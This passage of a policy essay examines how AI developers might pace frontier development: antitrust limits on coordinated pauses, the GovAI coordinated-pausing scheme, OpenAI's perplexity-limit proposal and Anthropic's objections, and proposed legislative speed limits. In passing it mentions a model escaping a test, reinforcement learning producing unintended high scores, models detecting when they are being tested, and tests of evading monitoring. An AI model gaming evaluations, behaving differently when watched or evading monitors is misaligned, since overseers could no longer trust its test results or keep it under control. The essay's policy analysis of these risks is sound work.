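Antitrust law probably allows competing companies to share safety research and warnings of attacks. But the 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission covers technical information, such as the signature of a piece of malware. As an article on Mondaq points out, the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company could therefore warn its rivals that its model had escaped from a test, but it would take a much larger legal risk by agreeing with them to stop training.

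### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, proposed exactly such an agreement to stop. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
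3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who enforces it.

| Version | Who checks | What enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
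|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer |
| Contract among developers | The other developers | Contractual penalties, with an arbitrator for disputes | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Each developer's agreement with the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

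Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because money and prestige may matter more to a company than bad publicity. They are also sceptical of the contract, since a developer could ignore it and pay the penalty. A larger penalty would weaken that objection, but American courts may refuse to enforce a very large one, as described earlier. They find the shared auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would work best and what companies might accept.

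They suggest that separate agreements with a third party might also avoid the antitrust problem, but say they aren't antitrust experts. AC-Treuhand's history gives reason to doubt this. An auditor that collects secret information from every competitor and tells them all when to hold back does much the same job as AC-Treuhand did, though for a better purpose and in public. American courts can also find a conspiracy among companies that deal only with a common intermediary, if each company understands that its rivals are making the same promise.

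False alarms would be disruptive, because one failed test stops every developer. If each of six developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing in any year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If developers use different auditors, a developer that has fallen behind may even want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. The threshold for a pause therefore has to be high, but Alaga and Schuett don't define it or say how similar two models must be for both to stop.

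Under the scheme, the Hugging Face attack might have required Anthropic and Google to pause too in July 2026, if someone had classed their models as similar to OpenAI's. Before signing, a company would want to know whether its models would be classed that way.

### Measuring capability by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting perplexity, a number that developers already track. Companies first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it hasn't seen.

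Suppose a model gave the next four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of that is about 0.35. Perplexity is the inverse of this root, 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.04, and call it the loss.

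OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's own losses. The last two columns of the table convert them into more familiar terms, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4, able to benefit from reasoning step by step | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
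| A model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% |

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will come next. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit.

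A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a fixed limit on compute, which is that it wouldn't get looser as training methods improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The loosest of the treaty proposals discussed earlier, with a limit of 10²⁷, would have allowed all of those.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they didn't propose where to set the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal code, so outsiders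 can't reproduce them.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his own company's training losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, and a model can improve greatly in the second stage, reinforcement learning, while its loss stays the same.

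The OpenAI models in the next table illustrate this. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses such gains and proposed using it alongside other measurements.

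Kaplan also fears that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can train a model to score highly in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's models with more pretraining have recently shown less misaligned behaviour on its automated tests, though they may also be better at detecting that they are being tested.

Companies could also cheat on the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model would surely remain so without using the letter Z. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its developer makes it assign a one-in-a-million probability to the correct token for 1 token in every 100. Its loss rises to about 0.82, so it looks weaker than the model that began solving open mathematical problems, although it has lost almost no useful ability.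 An evaluator with access to the model would probably notice such a crude trick, but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that freezing perplexity for a few months would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing. One alternative is to limit the compute companies spend on making AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to escape it. When in doubt, they would count an activity towards the limit. The safest definition would include everything an AI company does, but it would leave no exempt compute for safety research.

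Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, embedded evaluators and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor. A combination is harder to cheat than a single number, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a company has broken the rule, so it needs a stronger judge.

### Speed limits set by law

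Amodei would make the state that judge. In his second essay, Amodei outlines five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises what each would require:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
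3. Embedded evaluators get employee-like access.
4. A waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, applies before a powerful new model can help develop its successors.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's proposal, and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The main difference is that OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies, while Amodei relies on a law, which would largely remove the antitrust problem.

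The waiting period is the easiest of the five to check, because it runs between two dates. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, it would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could extend it considerably. "Significantly" would need a careful definition. If the rule covered only models that beat their predecessor by five points on some index, a company could release one that was four points better every month and never wait. Comparing each model with the last one that had waited would prevent this.

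The first principle is easier to evade. thezvi expects that companies can write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and notes that Anthropic already keeps a framework for complying with California's law separate from its own policy. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, thinks slowing its development isn't enough.

### Safety measure or moat

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers share this worry. The objection is hard to answer because a slowdown has to bind newcomers, and a cartel would also want a rule that restrains them. New competitors were one of the main things that broke up the cartels Levenstein and Suslow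 studied, and an AI company that hadn't signed the agreement could overtake those that had.

How much the rule protects the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose the leading company's model has a loss of 0.76 and a smaller rival's has a loss of 0.85. Under a common capability ceiling set at a loss of 0.76, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. If each company may instead improve by only 0.02 a year, the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely. Requiring expensive audits of every developer, however small, would also protect the leaders. Ferguson's objection is therefore strong against annual improvement limits and universal audits, but much weaker against a ceiling that applies only at the frontier.

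Even a ceiling could benefit the leading companies, because they would save money on training while their customers waited for better models, much as the car makers did by delaying cleaner exhausts. An exemption should therefore cover only the safety limit and leave companies competing on price. It should also expire unless Congress renews it. Congress gave insurers a broad antitrust exemption in 1945 and didn't remove most of it for health insurers until 2021.

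Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm they cause just because they complied with federal rules. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to make these requests, so they are some evidence of good faith, but Anthropic would still gain if the rules burdened its competitors more than it. Congress can write a rule that gives newcomers a fair chance without determining the companies' motives.

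Whether the delay is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe. If holding back better models for a year cost the public $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the delay would have to cut that chance by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Reasonable people disagree about whether it would. Under the 1978 ruling, companies can't expect a court to accept a private agreement that makes this trade-off for the public, so they need Congress to make it.
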